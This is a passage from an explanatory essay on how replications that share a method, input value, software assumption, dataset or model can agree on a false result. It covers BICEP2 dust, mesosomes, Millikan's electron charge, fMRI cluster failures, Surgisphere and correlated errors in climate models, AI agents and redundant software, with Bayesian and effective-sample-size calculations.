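Planck had mapped the polarization of the whole sky at seven frequencies up to 353 GHz, where dust is much brighter. In September 2014, Adam and colleagues used the 353 GHz map to estimate the dust at 150 GHz. They found that astronomers could not look for these B-modes anywhere in the sky without subtracting foregrounds. Around the BICEP2 patch, they estimated a dust power of 0.013 square microkelvins. Flauger and colleagues had calculated that about 0.011 would explain the excess without any gravitational waves. But Planck's map of this small area was noisy, and the estimate was uncertain by about 30%.

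The two teams therefore combined their data. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) compared the 150 GHz map from BICEP2 and the Keck Array with the Planck maps. The method depends on how brightness changes with frequency. In the units used for these maps, the cosmic microwave background is equally bright at every frequency, but dust is about 25 times brighter at 353 GHz than at 150 GHz.

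Multiplying two maps together point by point and averaging gives the power that they have in common. If the power at 150 GHz is 1, the two explanations predict:

| Maps multiplied | All dust | All gravitational waves |
|---|---|---|
| 150 GHz with itself | 1 | 1 |
| 150 GHz with 353 GHz | 25 | 1 |
| 353 GHz with itself | 625 | 1 |

BICEP2 and the Keck Array had both measured the quantity in the first row, where the predictions are the same. The joint analysis measured all three. The middle row was the most useful because the noise in the Planck map is unrelated to the noise in the South Pole map, so it tends to average out when the maps are multiplied together.

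The same reasoning gives the amount of each component. Let C be the power at 150 GHz from the early universe, including lensing, and D the power from dust. The 150 GHz map multiplied by itself gives A, and the two maps multiplied together give X:

A = C + D

X = C + 25D

Dividing X by 25 and subtracting it from A removes the dust, which leaves 24/25 of C. So

C = (25A − X) / 24

The teams used a version of this subtraction as a check. For their main result, they fitted dust and gravitational waves together, using Planck's 217 GHz map as well.

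The maps at 150 and 353 GHz showed the same B-mode pattern, and it was much brighter at 353 GHz, as dust should be. The fit detected dust at 5.1σ. The best-fit value of r fell from 0.20 to about 0.05, with an upper limit of 0.12 at 95% confidence. A sky with dust and no gravitational waves would give a result at least this far from zero about 8% of the time, so even the 0.05 was not a detection.

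In the joint paper, Ade and colleagues concluded that a "substantial amount" of the signal was dust. *An Introduction to the Planck Mission* goes further and attributes the signal to dust rather than the microwave background. The joint data did not establish this. They removed the evidence for a contribution from gravitational waves but did not rule out a small one.

The joint analysis also relied on an assumption. Planck's data were too noisy to measure how the dust's brightness changed with frequency in this one patch, so the teams took the factor of 25 from other parts of the sky. When they made the dust brighten more slowly or more quickly with frequency, the best value of r moved between about 0.02 and 0.07. They also found that the total brightness of the dust in the patch changed with frequency as they had assumed. The result could therefore have been somewhat off, but no plausible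 frequency dependence brought r back to 0.20. The original claim was much more fragile, since changing the polarization fraction from 5% to 13% would have removed the signal entirely.

Planck's E-mode map of the patch, made at nearly the same frequency, also provided a check on the telescopes. It matched the map from the South Pole, and the teams estimated that any mismatch due to the instruments was below 2%.

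BICEP2 and the Keck Array correctly recorded B-modes in the sky, but the interpretation relied on a shared, unsound assumption about the foreground. As with the kidney-stone sparkles, whether the B-modes count as an artifact depends on what the researcher wants to know. They were a good measurement for an astronomer studying galactic dust, but for a cosmologist who wanted to know r, the value of 0.20 was an artifact of observing at one frequency and assuming that the dust was faint.

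Philosophers of science have general arguments for varying methods, but in this case it was crucial which part of the method varied. The Keck Array changed the cooling, the mount and the readout chips, which could only expose faults in those parts. Changing the frequency helped because signals from dust and gravitational waves vary differently with frequency. Observing at a lower frequency would have worked too. Flauger and colleagues had calculated that at 100 GHz, gravitational waves with r = 0.2 would give a power of about 0.015 square microkelvins, while dust and other foregrounds would give less than 0.01. The Keck team retuned two of their receivers to 95 GHz in 2014.

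### The search since 2015

Astronomers have still not detected gravitational waves from inflation. The upper limit on r fell to 0.09 with data up to 2014, 0.062 with data up to 2015 and 0.036 with data up to 2018, according to *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025). *A Global Overview of Starobinsky Inflation beyond slow-roll with CMB-BAO data* (2026) still gives 0.036 as the current limit, less than a fifth of the value announced in 2014. This limit comes from BICEP and Keck maps at 95, 150 and 220 GHz, together with maps from Planck and the earlier WMAP satellite at seven more frequencies between 23 and 353 GHz. The analysis uses these maps to estimate r and the foregrounds together.

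*Inflation at the End of 2025* (2025) reports a slightly lower limit on r, 0.034, from the BICEP and Keck data combined with data from Planck and two other ground-based telescopes. But it reports that the additional microwave background data did not change the limit. Both limits therefore rest on the BICEP and Keck data, and an error in those data would affect both.

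## Other cases, by what the studies shared

The two South Pole experiments shared a dusty patch of sky, and the N-ray observers shared a detector they read by eye. Researchers can also share a way of preparing samples, a number from someone else's experiment, the assumptions in their software, or a company's database. Each of these has undermined a set of published results, for between two weeks and about 25 years. Climate scientists have also tried to measure how much a group of studies has in common.

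### Shared preparation: bacterial mesosomes

Electron microscopes can show structures inside a bacterium that are too small for a light microscope. In the 1950s and 1960s, microscopists usually hardened and preserved the cells with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide, a step called fixation, and then cut them into very thin slices.

In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier saw folded pockets of membrane inside bacteria prepared in this way. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James found one in the middle of a cell and named it the mesosome. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls the functions biologists proposed for it. Woutera van Iterson in Amsterdam thought mesosomes were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in more complex cells. Antoinette Ryter found them touching the DNA of *Bacillus subtilis*. She proposed that they fastened the DNA to the cell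 membrane and split in two when the cell divided, separating the two copies of the DNA. This fitted a 1963 theory that the growing membrane pulls the copies apart. By 1968 at least four groups had described the structures, and all had used fixed cells.

Around 1967 Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began to study *B. subtilis* by freeze-fracturing, and he found no mesosomes. The microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the replica. The technique needs no chemical fixation, and yeast cells frozen for it could grow again after thawing.

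This result alone was inconclusive, because freeze-fracturing might have failed to show mesosomes that were there. But when Nanninga fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared. The technique could therefore show them, and the difference between the two sets of cells was the chemical. Like Wood when he removed the prism, Nanninga had taken away one suspect part and kept the rest.

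A new method can bring new errors. The inventors of freeze-fracturing thought that a frozen membrane broke along its surfaces, until Daniel Branton showed in 1966 that it splits down the middle. This error did not weaken Nanninga's comparison, because he had fractured both sets of cells in the same way.

When Nanninga presented the results at conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility. His 1971 paper ended by advising only that "some care is needed" in interpreting mesosomes in fixed cells, which he says was milder than his real opinion. Biologists generally accepted that mesosomes were artifacts by the late 1970s, about 25 years after the first sighting. The challenge had come from inside a laboratory whose head believed in mesosomes. A colleague recalls in a memoir, *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, that van Iterson saw support for the membrane theory in her images while Nanninga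 was sceptical. Changing the method did more to expose the artifact than working in different laboratories had.

Fixation has misled biologists about other cells too. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* gives the example of sea-urchin eggs, in which a fixative produced large membrane bubbles. Mesosomes may still be a sign of a damaged membrane. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, mesosome-like structures often appeared in *B. subtilis* treated with a toxic compound but were not conspicuous in untreated cells. Other antibacterial agents have a similar effect.

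### Shared input value: the charge of the electron

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching tiny charged oil drops move through air between two metal plates. He timed each drop as it fell, then switched on an electric field and timed it again. The calculation has two steps. A falling drop soon reaches a steady speed v, at which the drag of the air balances its weight, and this gives its radius:

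r = √(9ηv / 2ρg)

where η is the viscosity of air (its resistance to flow), ρ the density of the oil and g the acceleration due to gravity. If a field of strength E then makes the drop rise at speed u, its charge is

q = 6πηr(v + u) / E

apart from small corrections. Every charge came out as a whole-number multiple of one smallest amount, the charge of the electron, e.

Both steps use the viscosity, so the calculated charge is proportional to η<sup>3/2</sup>, and a viscosity 0.4% too low makes the charge 0.6% too low. Timing more drops, even in another laboratory, does not correct this error if the calculation uses the same η. One of Millikan's stated aims was a value whose accuracy depended only on how well physicists could measure the viscosity of air (Millikan, 1910).

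Millikan's final value for the electron's charge, in 1917, was (4.774 ± 0.002) × 10<sup>−10</sup> electrostatic units. The modern value is 4.803 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, so his error was nearly 15 times his stated uncertainty. According to NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, his figure for the viscosity of air came almost entirely from a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental error. AIP calls the viscosity figure plausible but wrong.

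The error came to light through a method that did not involve air. The Faraday constant, F, is the charge needed to deposit one mole of silver from a solution, and Avogadro's number, N, is the number of atoms in a mole. Each silver atom takes up one unit of charge, so

e = F / N

Physicists found F by weighing the silver that a known current deposited. They found N by measuring the spacing of atoms in a crystal with X-rays and combining it with the crystal's density and molecular weight.

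X-rays could provide this independent check only once physicists measured X-ray wavelengths directly, with finely ruled gratings. Before that, they calculated the spacing in crystals from a value of Avogadro's number derived from Millikan's charge, so their X-ray measurements contained his error.

SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists many of the published results. Converted to Millikan's units, some of them are:

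| Year | Physicist | Method | Charge (10<sup>−10</sup> electrostatic units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 4.774 ± 0.002 (as NIST gives it) |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 4.774 ± 0.007 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 4.793 ± 0.014 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 4.806 ± 0.003 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 4.8036 ± 0.0005 |

Wadlund's result shows the risk of relying on one change of method. As of 1928, two very different experiments agreed on the wrong number.

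The physicist Richard Feynman later gave a psychological explanation for this kind of agreement. He said physicists looked hard for a mistake when they got a value far above Millikan's but not when they got one close to his, so the published figures rose gradually. The X-ray values in the table do rise at first, but there is little evidence for Feynman's explanation. SciPython counts only two experiments that did not use oil drops and seem tied to Millikan's figure, and the uncertainty range of one of them includes the modern value.

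In the late 1930s, about 20 years after Millikan's final result, physicists traced most of the discrepancy to his value for the viscosity of air. His observations of the drops were sound, and when physicists recalculated his old data with a better viscosity figure, the result agreed with the X-ray value.

### Shared assumptions and code: brain-imaging software

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. It divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes called voxels. If researchers test every voxel separately, some will seem active by chance, so they often look for clusters instead. They mark each voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then check whether any group of neighbouring marked voxels is too large to be noise. The software should keep the chance of finding even one false cluster in the whole brain at 5%.

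To calculate how large a cluster can arise from noise alone, the software needs an estimate of how closely the noise in one voxel resembles the noise nearby. The three most widely used packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, all assumed that this resemblance fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve and that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. In real scans, the resemblance extends further than the curve allows and the noise is smoother in some regions than in others, so noise can produce larger clusters than the packages predicted.

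Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the packages on data they knew contained nothing to find. They analysed scans of 396 healthy people resting in the scanner as if each person had been doing a task on a fixed schedule. They drew groups at random and had the software look for activity linked to the imaginary task, or for differences between groups. Over nearly two million analyses, the rate of false clusters reached 60% at some settings.

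The published version of the study, *Cluster failure*, followed in 2016. Thomas Nichols, one of its authors, summarized the results in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) on the blog of his group, NISOx. With a lenient preliminary threshold of p = 0.01, the software could find false clusters at least half of the time. With a stricter threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still almost always above 5%.

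The team also discovered a 15-year-old bug in AFNI. Many news reports concentrated on it, but it explained little of the excess in false positives. *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017) gives an example in which fixing the bug lowered the false-positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% at the lenient threshold. The other two packages did not have this bug and still produced too many false clusters. A team that checked its result by running the same data through a second package would have changed the code but kept the faulty assumptions.

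A permutation test avoids both assumptions. It shuffles the group labels many times and records how large the clusters get in the data. The test kept false positives close to 5% when the team compared two groups, but not always when they tested a single group for activity. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) attributed the remaining errors to signals from the body, such as those in large veins. These occur in the same place in everyone, so subtracting one group from another removes them, but in a test on one group they can look like brain activity. After the team filtered out these signals and tested for both increases and decreases, the false positive rate fell to about 5%.

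Replication with new volunteers would catch many of the false clusters. Even at an error rate of 50%, two separate studies of a nonexistent effect will both find a false cluster only one time in four, and those clusters must also be in the same part of the brain for the studies to seem to agree. But the false clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the back of the brain where the noise is especially smooth. False results from different laboratories would therefore coincide more often than if the clusters fell at random.

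The 2016 paper gave the impression that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. Nichols wrote that he regretted this number, and he and his co-authors published a correction. He roughly estimated the number affected by multiplying 40,000 by the proportion of papers with original data (80%), then by the proportions of those that corrected for multiple tests (59%), used clusters (79%) and set a lenient threshold (24%). This gives about 3,600, which he reported as around 3,500. The 2018 paper lowered the estimate to about 2,500 out of 23,000. Many of these papers may still be right, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests, which is a more basic fault.

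Two developers of SPM, Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a lenient threshold, and that this was well known. Many users seem not to have known it. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that of 270 studies using clusters, 121 used a threshold more lenient than 0.001 and 21 did not report one. FSL's default threshold was 0.01.

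The fault lasted so long partly because scanning people is expensive. Developers had mostly tested their methods on simulated noise, which is much simpler than the noise from a living brain. Eklund and colleagues could run their test because other laboratories had made their scans public.

### Shared dataset: the Surgisphere papers

In the spring of 2020, the American company Surgisphere claimed to have a database of health records from COVID-19 patients around the world. Two prominent papers used it, one in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and one in *The Lancet*. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes an April preprint that also used the database and reported a death rate of 0.7% among patients who took the drug ivermectin and 18.6% among those who did not.

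On 22 May, *The Lancet* published its paper on the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that the journal warned readers on 2 June that it had received serious scientific questions about the study, and that some of the authors retracted it on 5 June because they had been unable to complete an independent audit of the data.

The concern was that nobody could verify the data, not that someone had made an honest error. *Open science saves lives* includes both journal papers among those retracted over possible fabrication or falsification. The three studies asked different questions, so they were not replications of one another, but all depended on the same records. A second team of statisticians could have reanalysed the database perfectly without learning whether the records were genuine. To find out, they would have needed access to the hospitals' own files.

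Researchers could measure the effect of hydroxychloroquine without Surgisphere's data. On the day of the retraction, the investigators running RECOVERY, a large British trial, stopped giving the drug to new participants because their own data showed that it did not reduce deaths. A conclusion can lose the support of a doubtful dataset and still be true.

### Measuring what climate models share

Climate scientists often average the projections of many models in the hope that the models' errors will cancel out. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010; journal version 2011) examined how independent those errors were in 24 of the models used for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

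They compared each model's simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and sea temperature. The resulting maps of each model's errors were often alike. For winter rainfall, the correlation between a model's error map and the average error map for all 24 models ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

Pennell and Reichler then estimated the effective number of models. It would be 24 if the error maps were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical, and probability theory provides ways to calculate the values in between. First, they removed from each map the part that matched the average map, in order to look for similarities beyond the errors common to the whole group. The effective number was still only 7.5 by one method and 9 by another. When they left the common errors in, the first method gave between 3 and 4. (The second method removes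 most of the common error automatically, so its result hardly changed.)

The lower figure is more relevant to anyone who relies on the average, because averaging does not cancel an error common to all the models. But the figure may exaggerate how much error the models share. Pennell and Reichler subtracted the same observations from every model, so any mistake in the observations would look like an error shared by every model.

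Adding more models brought little new information. Twelve models contained about 75% of the information in all 24. A 25th would have added only 1 to 1.5%, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

Most of the similarity was between models from different institutions. Nine pairs had unusually similar errors, and the models in each pair came from the same institution or shared code, but removing six of these models raised the effective number by less than 10%. Pennell and Reichler suggest that the wider similarity arises because modellers everywhere use similar levels of detail, numerical methods and approximations for small-scale processes.

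Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, also found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models with the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of a model. Their family tree shows which models are most closely related, but those relationships do not account for the errors that unrelated models share.

Annan (2017) pointed out that climate scientists often used the word "independent" without defining it, and proposed starting from the statistical definition. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, reviewed practical ways to handle dependence between models, such as giving some models less weight, using only a subset of them, and testing the result on held-back data.

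Pennell and Reichler measured how models erred in simulating the average climate of the recent past. Models that make similar errors there may not make similar errors about future trends, which nobody can check the same way until the observations exist. Researchers can measure shared error directly only in cases where they already know the answer.

### What exposed the problems, and what case histories leave out

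| Case | What the studies shared | Studies affected | What exposed the problem | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesosomes | Chemical fixation | Work by at least four groups | Freezing cells without fixing them | About 16 years to the first contrary evidence, 25 to general acceptance |
| Electron charge | A value for the viscosity of air | Millikan's results from many drops | X-ray measurements of crystals | About 20 years |
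| Brain imaging | Assumptions in three software packages | Roughly 2,500 to 3,500 papers at the worst setting | Scans of people who were doing no task | At least 15 years |
| Surgisphere | A company's database | Two journal papers and a preprint | Outside questions and a failed audit | Two weeks for the *Lancet* paper |

These cases show that competent researchers can agree because their methods share a fault, and that the agreement can last for decades. It ended when Nanninga left out the fixative, when the X-ray physicists used a method that didn't depend on the viscosity of air, and when Eklund and colleagues used data for which they knew the right answer.

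Case histories cannot show how common reproducible artifacts are, because historians can only write about the ones that somebody exposed. The historical record would contain ten cases if science had produced ten such artifacts and researchers had found them all, or if it had produced a thousand and researchers had missed 990.

How long it takes to expose an artifact is uncertain for the same reason. An artifact that takes 80 years to come to light will be missing from a list drawn up after 50, so the known cases make exposure look faster than it is. They may also make changing methods look like a more reliable remedy than it is, since an artifact stays hidden if every available method shares the fault.

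Selection can also make artifacts look more common than they are. Many results that researchers first confirmed with shared equipment later held up under other methods, but few people write histories of them.

Even after researchers expose a fault, they may not be able to count the false results it caused. Eklund and colleagues concluded in 2018 that for most of the affected brain-imaging papers, nobody will ever know whether the finding would survive reanalysis, because the researchers did not archive their data. To estimate properly how common these artifacts are, researchers would have to pick replicated findings at random and retest each one with a method that avoids whatever the original studies and replications shared.

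## What probability theory says about agreement between dependent studies

Nobody knows how common reproducible artifacts are. But if we assume a rate, we can calculate how much a successful replication should raise confidence in a result, and how much smaller that increase should be when the studies might share a fault.

### A rare effect and a more common artifact

Suppose an experiment appears to violate a well-established physical law, such as the conservation of energy. Before seeing the data, a physicist considers three explanations and gives each a probability:

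- The law really does fail under these conditions (0.001).
- The apparatus has a fault that makes the law seem to fail, and everyone who repeats the experiment will use the same apparatus (0.05).
- Neither is true, so a positive result would be a fluke (0.949).

The experiment gives a positive result 90% of the time if the violation is real, 90% of the time if the fault is present, and 5% of the time otherwise. To update the probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the physicist multiplies each one by the chance of the observed result under that explanation, then divides by the total. After one positive result, the probability of a real violation is

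(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.949 × 0.05) = 0.0009 / 0.09335 ≈ 1.0%

Two other laboratories repeat the experiment with the same apparatus, and both get a positive result. Two more then test the claim with equipment and methods that leave out the suspect part, and both also get a positive result. The fault cannot affect these last two tests, so unless the violation is real, each had only a 5% chance of coming out positive.

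| Positive results so far | Real violation | Shared artifact | Fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5.0% | 94.9% |
| One | 1.0% | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Two, same apparatus | 1.9% | 92.7% | 5.4% |
| Three, same apparatus | 2.0% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| The same three, plus one through a second channel | 26% | 73% | 0.2% |
| The same three, plus one each through a second and a third channel | 87% | 13% | Under 0.1% |

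The first two replications almost rule out a fluke, but they mainly raise the probability of an artifact. The artifact was initially 50 times as likely as a real violation, and it stays 50 times as likely because each positive result has a probability of 0.9 under either explanation. However many laboratories repeat the experiment with this apparatus, the probability of a real violation cannot exceed 1 in 51, or about 2%.

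A positive result through a new channel is 18 times as likely if the violation is real as if it is not (0.9 against 0.05). One such result therefore raises the odds of a real violation from 1:50 to 18:50, and a second raises them to 324:50. If the first three studies had each used a different channel, the probability of a real violation would already have been 76%.

The second new test needs to differ from the first. If a fault in the new equipment caused the first test's positive result, a repeat would probably also be positive, and the probability would stay at about a quarter.

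A physicist who forgot about the fault, and added its 5% probability to that of a fluke, would put the probability of a real violation at 85% after three studies with the same apparatus. The mistake is so large because the claim was so unlikely to begin with. Confidence can rise no higher than the starting probability of the effect divided by the combined starting probabilities of the effect and the artifact. For a more ordinary claim with a starting probability of 0.3, confidence could reach 86% with the same 5% risk of a fault.

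Further confirmations can lower the probability that a claim is true. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this effect for police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that in 1% of line-ups, some bias leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then declines, because long runs of agreement are more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one.

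The same would happen in the physics example if the fault produced a positive result 99% of the time, as a software bug that affects almost every run might. The probability of a real violation would peak at 1.6% after two studies and fall below 0.8% after ten.

Repetition does eventually help if the faulty test's results still depend a little on the truth, as Gunn and colleagues also note. But if the fault gave a positive result 85% of the time and a real violation gave one 90% of the time, it would take 69 positive results in a row to make the two explanations equally likely.

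The physicist E. T. Jaynes used similar reasoning in his textbook on probability. The section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* discusses a woman who reportedly guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, when chance would have given about 7,420. The gap of almost 26 standard deviations is far too large to be luck. Jaynes was still not persuaded, because he thought that recording errors, selective reporting and trickery were all more likely than telepathy and could explain the score equally well. More correct guesses would only have made him more confident that one of these was the cause. To persuade him, advocates of telepathy would first have to show that the other explanations were less likely than telepathy.

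Jaynes admitted that such scepticism can be wrong. Educated people once dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at Laigle in France in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine, which were a different kind of evidence from eyewitness reports.

The percentages in the physics example depend on starting probabilities that nobody can measure. The example also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although the BICEP2 signal could have come partly from dust and partly from gravitational waves. It assumes that every study with the same apparatus has the same chance of a positive result, but Buzbas and Devezer (2026) point out that exact replications are rarely attainable. It compares only complete dependence with complete independence. Claveau found in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that, between these extremes, more independence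 does not always strengthen confirmation.

### The effective number of replications

Many studies estimate a quantity rather than give a yes or no. For these, a simple formula shows how many error-independent studies a group of dependent ones is worth. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives it for AI agents that report on the same evidence. (A Sybil attack is one in which a single participant poses as many.)

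The model is the one behind the ten weighings on a shared scale, where each reading contains a shared error b and a separate random error. Before anyone has checked the scale, b is unknown and may be positive or negative. Let σ² be the variance of the shared error (its average squared size), and ν² the variance of the separate errors. A single reading has total variance v = σ² + ν², and the correlation between the errors of any two readings is the shared part of this total:

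ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Averaging m readings divides the separate variance by m and leaves the shared variance alone, so the average has variance σ² + ν²/m. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. In terms of v and ρ, the precision of m reports is

J = m / (v[1 + ρ(m − 1)])

Independent reports would have precision m/v. The effective number of replications is therefore

m<sub>eff</sub> = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

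Ten replications with a correlation of ρ = 0.7 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 0.7 × 9) = 1.37 independent ones. Adding more replications raises this effective number toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. With a correlation of 0.1, ten replications are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones.

| Replications | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.37 | 1.10 |
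| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 1.43 | 1.11 |

High correlations are realistic for AI systems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.9 between repeated numerical estimates by one model, and about 0.6 between different models, on most of its question sets. Even low correlations matter when there are many studies. A correlation of 0.1 would make 24 climate models equivalent to about seven independent ones, close to the lower of the two estimates that Pennell and Reichler made after removing the errors common to the whole group.

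For the ten weighings, suppose that scales of this make are typically off by 2 grams in either direction, and that the random error is 1 gram. Then ρ is 4/5, and the ten weighings are as informative as 1.22 independent ones. Allowing for the shared error would widen the laboratories' result from 102.0 ± 0.6 grams to about 102 ± 4 grams, which includes the true weight.

Survey statisticians have corrected for dependence between responses since at least the 1960s, because people from the same district tend to give similar answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits on that number "remarkably low".

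Bara adds a second shared error for agents that run on the same AI model. Such agents may misread the evidence in similar ways, so their separate errors are not fully separate. If γ is the correlation between their reading errors, the total correlation becomes

ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

Suppose errors in the shared source and errors in reading it contribute equal variance to each agent's result. If the agents' reading errors are independent, the correlation ρ between their results is 0.5, and any number of agents provides at most as much information as two independent studies. If their reading errors have a correlation of 0.7, close to what Bara measured in one language model, ρ rises to 0.85 and the limit falls to 1.18 studies. Better evidence would reduce errors in the source but not the errors agents share in reading it.

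The formula is exact only if the errors follow a bell curve, every study is equally precise and every pair is equally correlated. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), which uses the same model for groups of AI agents, acknowledges that a single correlation is a simplification. The formula also assumes that the shared error is as likely to be positive as negative, but the error in BICEP2 could only be positive, because dust adds to the signal.

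A single effective number can also obscure which errors a replication tested for. The Keck Array's replication of BICEP2, for example, tested for instrument faults but not for dust. Anyone using the formula has to estimate ρ for the specific error they are worried about, from cases where they already know the right answer.

### Copies and independent reports can look identical

Suppose two AI agents both report that an effect is real. Their agreement is evidence if they reached this conclusion separately, but the second report adds nothing if the second agent copied the first. Bara proves that nobody can always draw the right conclusion from the reports alone.

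The proof uses a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each report is correct with probability p, and both reports are "yes". If the second report is a copy, the probability that the answer really is yes is just p. If the two reports are independent, both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², so the probability is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

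With p = 0.7, the right degree of belief is 0.70 if one report is a copy of the other and 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845 if the reports are independent. The reports are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same number for both. That number will be wrong by at least half the gap, about 0.07, in at least one case. Choosing the number at random does not lower this minimum for the average error.

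Someone who knows how often agents copy one another can still make a sensible estimate. If half of all second reports are copies, the best estimate after two yeses is 0.75, which is too high if the second report is a copy and too low if it is independent. Agreement also raises the probability that the second report is a copy from 50% to 63%, because copies always agree, while independent reports with this accuracy agree only 58% of the time.

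The theorem covers a single question. Two independent agents that are each right 70% of the time would disagree on about 42% of a long series of questions, so a long series without disagreement would be strong evidence of copying. But this inference requires knowing how accurate the agents are, since two independent agents that are almost always right would also rarely disagree.

Exact copying is the extreme case of dependence. Two agents that read the same document separately can each notice something the other missed, so the second report may add information. But Bara also shows that reports based only on one piece of evidence, however many there are, cannot together contain more information about the truth than that evidence does. Readers need to know where the reports came from to judge how strongly their agreement supports a conclusion, and even a full record of the sources may miss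 a common cause.

### Programs that fail on the same hard inputs

Agents that never copy each other and share no data can still make the same mistakes. Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make critical software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program. They hoped the versions would fail independently, so that if each failed once in 1,000 uses, two would fail together only once in a million.

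Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. They assumed that each team's program is a random draw from all the programs that teams might write, and that no team influences another. For each input x, they defined θ(x), which later writers call the difficulty of the input, as the proportion of these programs that fail on x.

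On any particular input, two programs fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But users don't know in advance which inputs will come up, so what matters is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and is zero only if every input that comes up is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, programs written by teams that had no contact will fail together more often than independence predicts.

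For example, suppose that programs fail with probability 0.01 on 90% of inputs and with probability 0.5 on the other 10%. The chance that one program fails on a random input is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.059², or about 0.0035. The actual figure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251

which is about seven times higher. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the chance that the other program fails too rises from 6% to 43%.

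We can treat replicators like programs and research problems like inputs. The rotating-body problem, which four different AI models set up in the same wrong way, was a hard input in this sense. Keeping replicators from communicating prevents copying but does not make the problem easier.

Taking a majority vote among more programs may not solve the problem. In the example, a vote among very many programs would almost always be right on the easy inputs but wrong half the time on the hard ones, so it would fail on 5% of all inputs, compared with 5.9% for a single program. If each program failed 60% of the time on the hard inputs, the majority would almost always be wrong there. The vote would then fail on 10% of all inputs, compared with 6.9% for a single program.

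Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs matter when the required reliability is high. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail about twice in 10,000 uses, where no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail. Engineers would need 17 versions to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

Inputs can be hard in this sense even if no programmer finds them difficult. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes nuclear-reactor software with an output that should be "yes" if any of several conditions is true. A program that wrongly counts one condition as true gives the wrong output only on inputs where all the conditions are false. Those inputs are the same for every program. If they make up 1% of all inputs, two programs with unrelated mistakes of this kind will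 both be wrong 100 times as often as independence predicts.

The model is a limited guide to replication. It gives averages over all the programs that teams might write, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. It also counts two programs as failing together whenever both fail on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differ. Replicators who are wrong in different ways will disagree, which reveals a problem, so the model overstates how often replicators will falsely confirm each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that the difficulty of an input is unlikely to be measurable in practice, because measuring it would take many independently written programs. Experiments in which researchers commissioned many versions of one program have nevertheless confirmed that joint failures are more common than independence predicts.

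### Deliberately different methods

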